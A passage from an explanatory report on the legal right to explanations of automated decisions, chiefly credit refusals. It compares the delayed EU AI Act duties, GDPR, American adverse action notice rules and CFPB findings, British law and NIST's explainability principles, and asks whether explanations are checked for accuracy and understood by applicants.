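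As of December 2026, none of these duties has any practical effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three. They will now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The regulation did not postpone the articles on incidents and explanations, which formally apply already. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the draft regulation, acknowledged that the right to an explanation would therefore have no practical effect until those rules apply. The final regulation postponed the same rules as the draft.

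Many applicants may have to wait even after December 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use by then until their design changes significantly. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so how long applicants wait will depend largely on whether retraining counts as such a change. For medical devices, the Commission must decide by August 2027 whether existing product law protects people equally well. Where it does, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those on instructions and oversight.

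The articles on instructions, oversight and explanations do not mention testing with readers. The wording on over-reliance is especially weak, since a provider might claim to meet it with an on-screen warning, which would not help anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones. The requirement that staff can interpret the output "correctly" is more demanding, and it is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate this without testing some staff. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check these requirements. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, and one of these could be the share of errors that the people overseeing the system detect.

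The Act treats banks as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial law, which were not written to find misleading explanations. Deployers in general must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for an applicant who follows a lender's advice, saves for two years and then finds that the advice was wrong.

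### Who will enforce the AI Act

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities will still supervise many systems provided by banks.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to order a company to provide access to a system and explain how the system works. The Office can also inspect the company's premises, order it to comply within a set time, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company that gives the Office incorrect or misleading information can be fined.

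It is unclear how often anyone will use such powers to correct an explanation. The Commission estimated in its presentation that the AI Office would need 53 more full-time staff for its new role, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. National supervision has started slowly. EU countries had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that about a year later only a limited number had officially told the Commission whom to contact.

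People will be able to complain to these authorities. According to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, an authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, which is weaker than a duty to decide whether a particular applicant received a false explanation. An applicant who wants a ruling on their own case will often do better under the GDPR, although CK's experience shows how long that can take.

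### Reasons in American refusal letters

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but for decades lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a written statement of specific reasons, called an adverse action notice, whether a person or a model made the decision.

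The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". This wording is close to the Court of Justice's "actually applied", and both rule out giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

The American rule does less to help applicants understand the reasons. Under the commentary, a lender may name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. A letter to the German applicant could cite "length of loan". The applicant might guess that 48 months was too long, but could not confirm this from the letter or learn from it what length the lender would have preferred.

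The best evidence on whether lenders check the reasons they give comes from *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. It describes examinations of car-loan companies whose models in some cases used more than 1,000 variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to make sure their notices met the rules, including in how they chose the reasons, and had not confirmed that their methods of choosing reasons produced accurate results.

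The examiners directed the lenders to test and validate those methods. By January 2025 the lenders had changed their procedures and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were reviewing. The CFPB accepts that some lenders use post-hoc methods such as SHAP, but expects them to be able to show that these methods are accurate. A lender cannot excuse itself by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain.

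These findings show that a legally required explanation can go out without anyone having checked it. The CFPB published no error rate, so the findings don't show how often the reasons were wrong. It also did not name or count the lenders, and it warns that "institutions" may refer to a single company. It does not mention any corrected letters to past applicants. The validation it required concerned whether the reasons were accurate, which a lender can establish without asking applicants what a letter means.

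The same report shows what examiners can do with access to a model. At credit card companies, they measured differences in outcomes between racial and ethnic groups, then used open-source software to build alternative models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the differences while predicting about as well. Bordt and colleagues similarly advise testing a system's decisions directly. An examiner who relied on the reasons in refusal letters could have missed the problem.

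The CFPB had explained its view of complex models in two circulars, from 2022 and 2023. These interpreted the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Applicants can sue lenders who break this duty, but applicants who believe a false reason will not sue, so most such faults will be found only if a regulator looks for them.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering important decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and housing. The original version required companies to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision in plain language, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

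### Britain and NIST's principles

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to fully automate significant decisions, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies that do this must give people information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and let them ask for a human to intervene. The Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

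The British rules give little detail about what the information must contain, but 2020 guidance from the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, gives more. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, the data behind it, and who is responsible for it. A refused applicant may need all three, because it is hard to contest the reasons without knowing whom to contact.

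NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a distinction that the laws often blur. Under its principles, a system should:

1. provide evidence or reasons for its outputs
2. make them understandable to the people they are intended for (NIST calls this "meaningful")
3. make them correctly reflect how the system reached the output ("explanation accuracy")
4. operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

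The second and third principles correspond to comprehension and faithfulness respectively, so they need different tests. In EU law, "meaningful" covers both. A lender could therefore send an authority a thorough technical validation and appear to have addressed the whole requirement.

The principles are voluntary, but regulators and large customers can still use them to ask a supplier for separate evidence on each one.

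### Eight hundred wrong letters

In the earlier example of a faulty model update, the lender found on 10 May that it had sent 800 applicants a false reason for refusing them. Under these rules, it should tell them the real reason without waiting for them to ask.

American law comes closest to requiring companies to find and correct misleading explanations. Regulation B excuses some mechanical, electronic or clerical errors in refusal letters if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. The lender must still correct an error as soon as possible after discovering it. A lender that had never validated its method of choosing which reasons to give would probably struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

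Under the GDPR, each applicant could demand the real reasons if the decision was fully automated. But applicants have to invoke the right of access themselves, and those who believe a false explanation have no reason to do so. If a data protection authority found out about the false explanation, it could order the lender to put things right.

Once the AI Act's duties take effect, the lender might also have to report the letters as a serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A false explanation could qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. However, the financial services examples in Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*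 are discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations. The Commission had not published its final guidance by the summer of 2026.

If the letters did qualify, the lender would have to report them by 25 May at the latest. Under the Act, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The lender can stop the letters at once, but should keep an exact copy of the faulty model before it changes anything. It would then have to take corrective action, though the article on incidents does not mention telling the 800 people who received the false reason.

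### Protection, paperwork and cost

The strongest evidence that a right to an explanation protects people is that explanations help them find errors in their data. In the British credit experiment, more than 90% of participants caught a false entry that appeared only in the lender's explanation. CK's case is evidence of a different benefit. Because she had a legal right to an explanation, the contradiction between her score and her explanation came before a court, though she did not get a prompt answer.

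The British experiment also shows why a right to an explanation is not enough. People who saw the lender's exact rule were worse at noticing when the lender had treated someone unreasonably. A lender could send that version and still comply with a law that requires true and intelligible reasons, because such a law does not require the explanation to help people contest a bad decision.

Critics who think these rights mainly produce paperwork can also cite CK's case. The city authority responsible for enforcing her right decided that the agency had done enough, even though a court had already ruled that it had not. The American car-loan companies were legally required to give reasons but had not checked that their methods chose the right ones. In both cases, the written explanations may not have been true.

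This is a stronger argument for checking explanations than for abolishing them. The car-loan companies started validating their methods after examiners told them to, which suggests that supervision can make a formality more useful. But the CFPB's report does not show that the reasons became more accurate or that any applicant was better off. Without figures on how many reasons changed after validation, or how many people successfully challenged a refusal, we cannot tell how much protection these rights provide.

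In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers justified delaying the Act's high-risk duties partly by the risk of a significant increase in costs. They attributed this risk to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which made it hard for companies to know what to do. The delay is little evidence of what testing explanations on readers would cost, because the high-risk duties do not include such tests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Omnibus did not change the Act's core obligations.

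The cost of an audience test per recipient depends mostly on how many people receive the explanation. For a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, paying the participants in the earlier test of refusal letters would cost about 10 cents per refusal. For a lender that refuses 1,000, it would cost more than $10 per refusal. Either lender would pay again each time it had to repeat the test. Staff time would add to both figures, and tests with scarce experts cost far more per participant.

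A duty to run a controlled experiment on every explanation would therefore be hard to justify, but the same objection does not apply to testing a letter that thousands of people receive. The Consumer Duty already makes this kind of distinction. Data protection authorities and lending regulators could make it too, without new powers to order experiments. When they ask a large lender to show that the reasons it gives applicants are accurate, they could also ask what evidence it has that applicants understand them.
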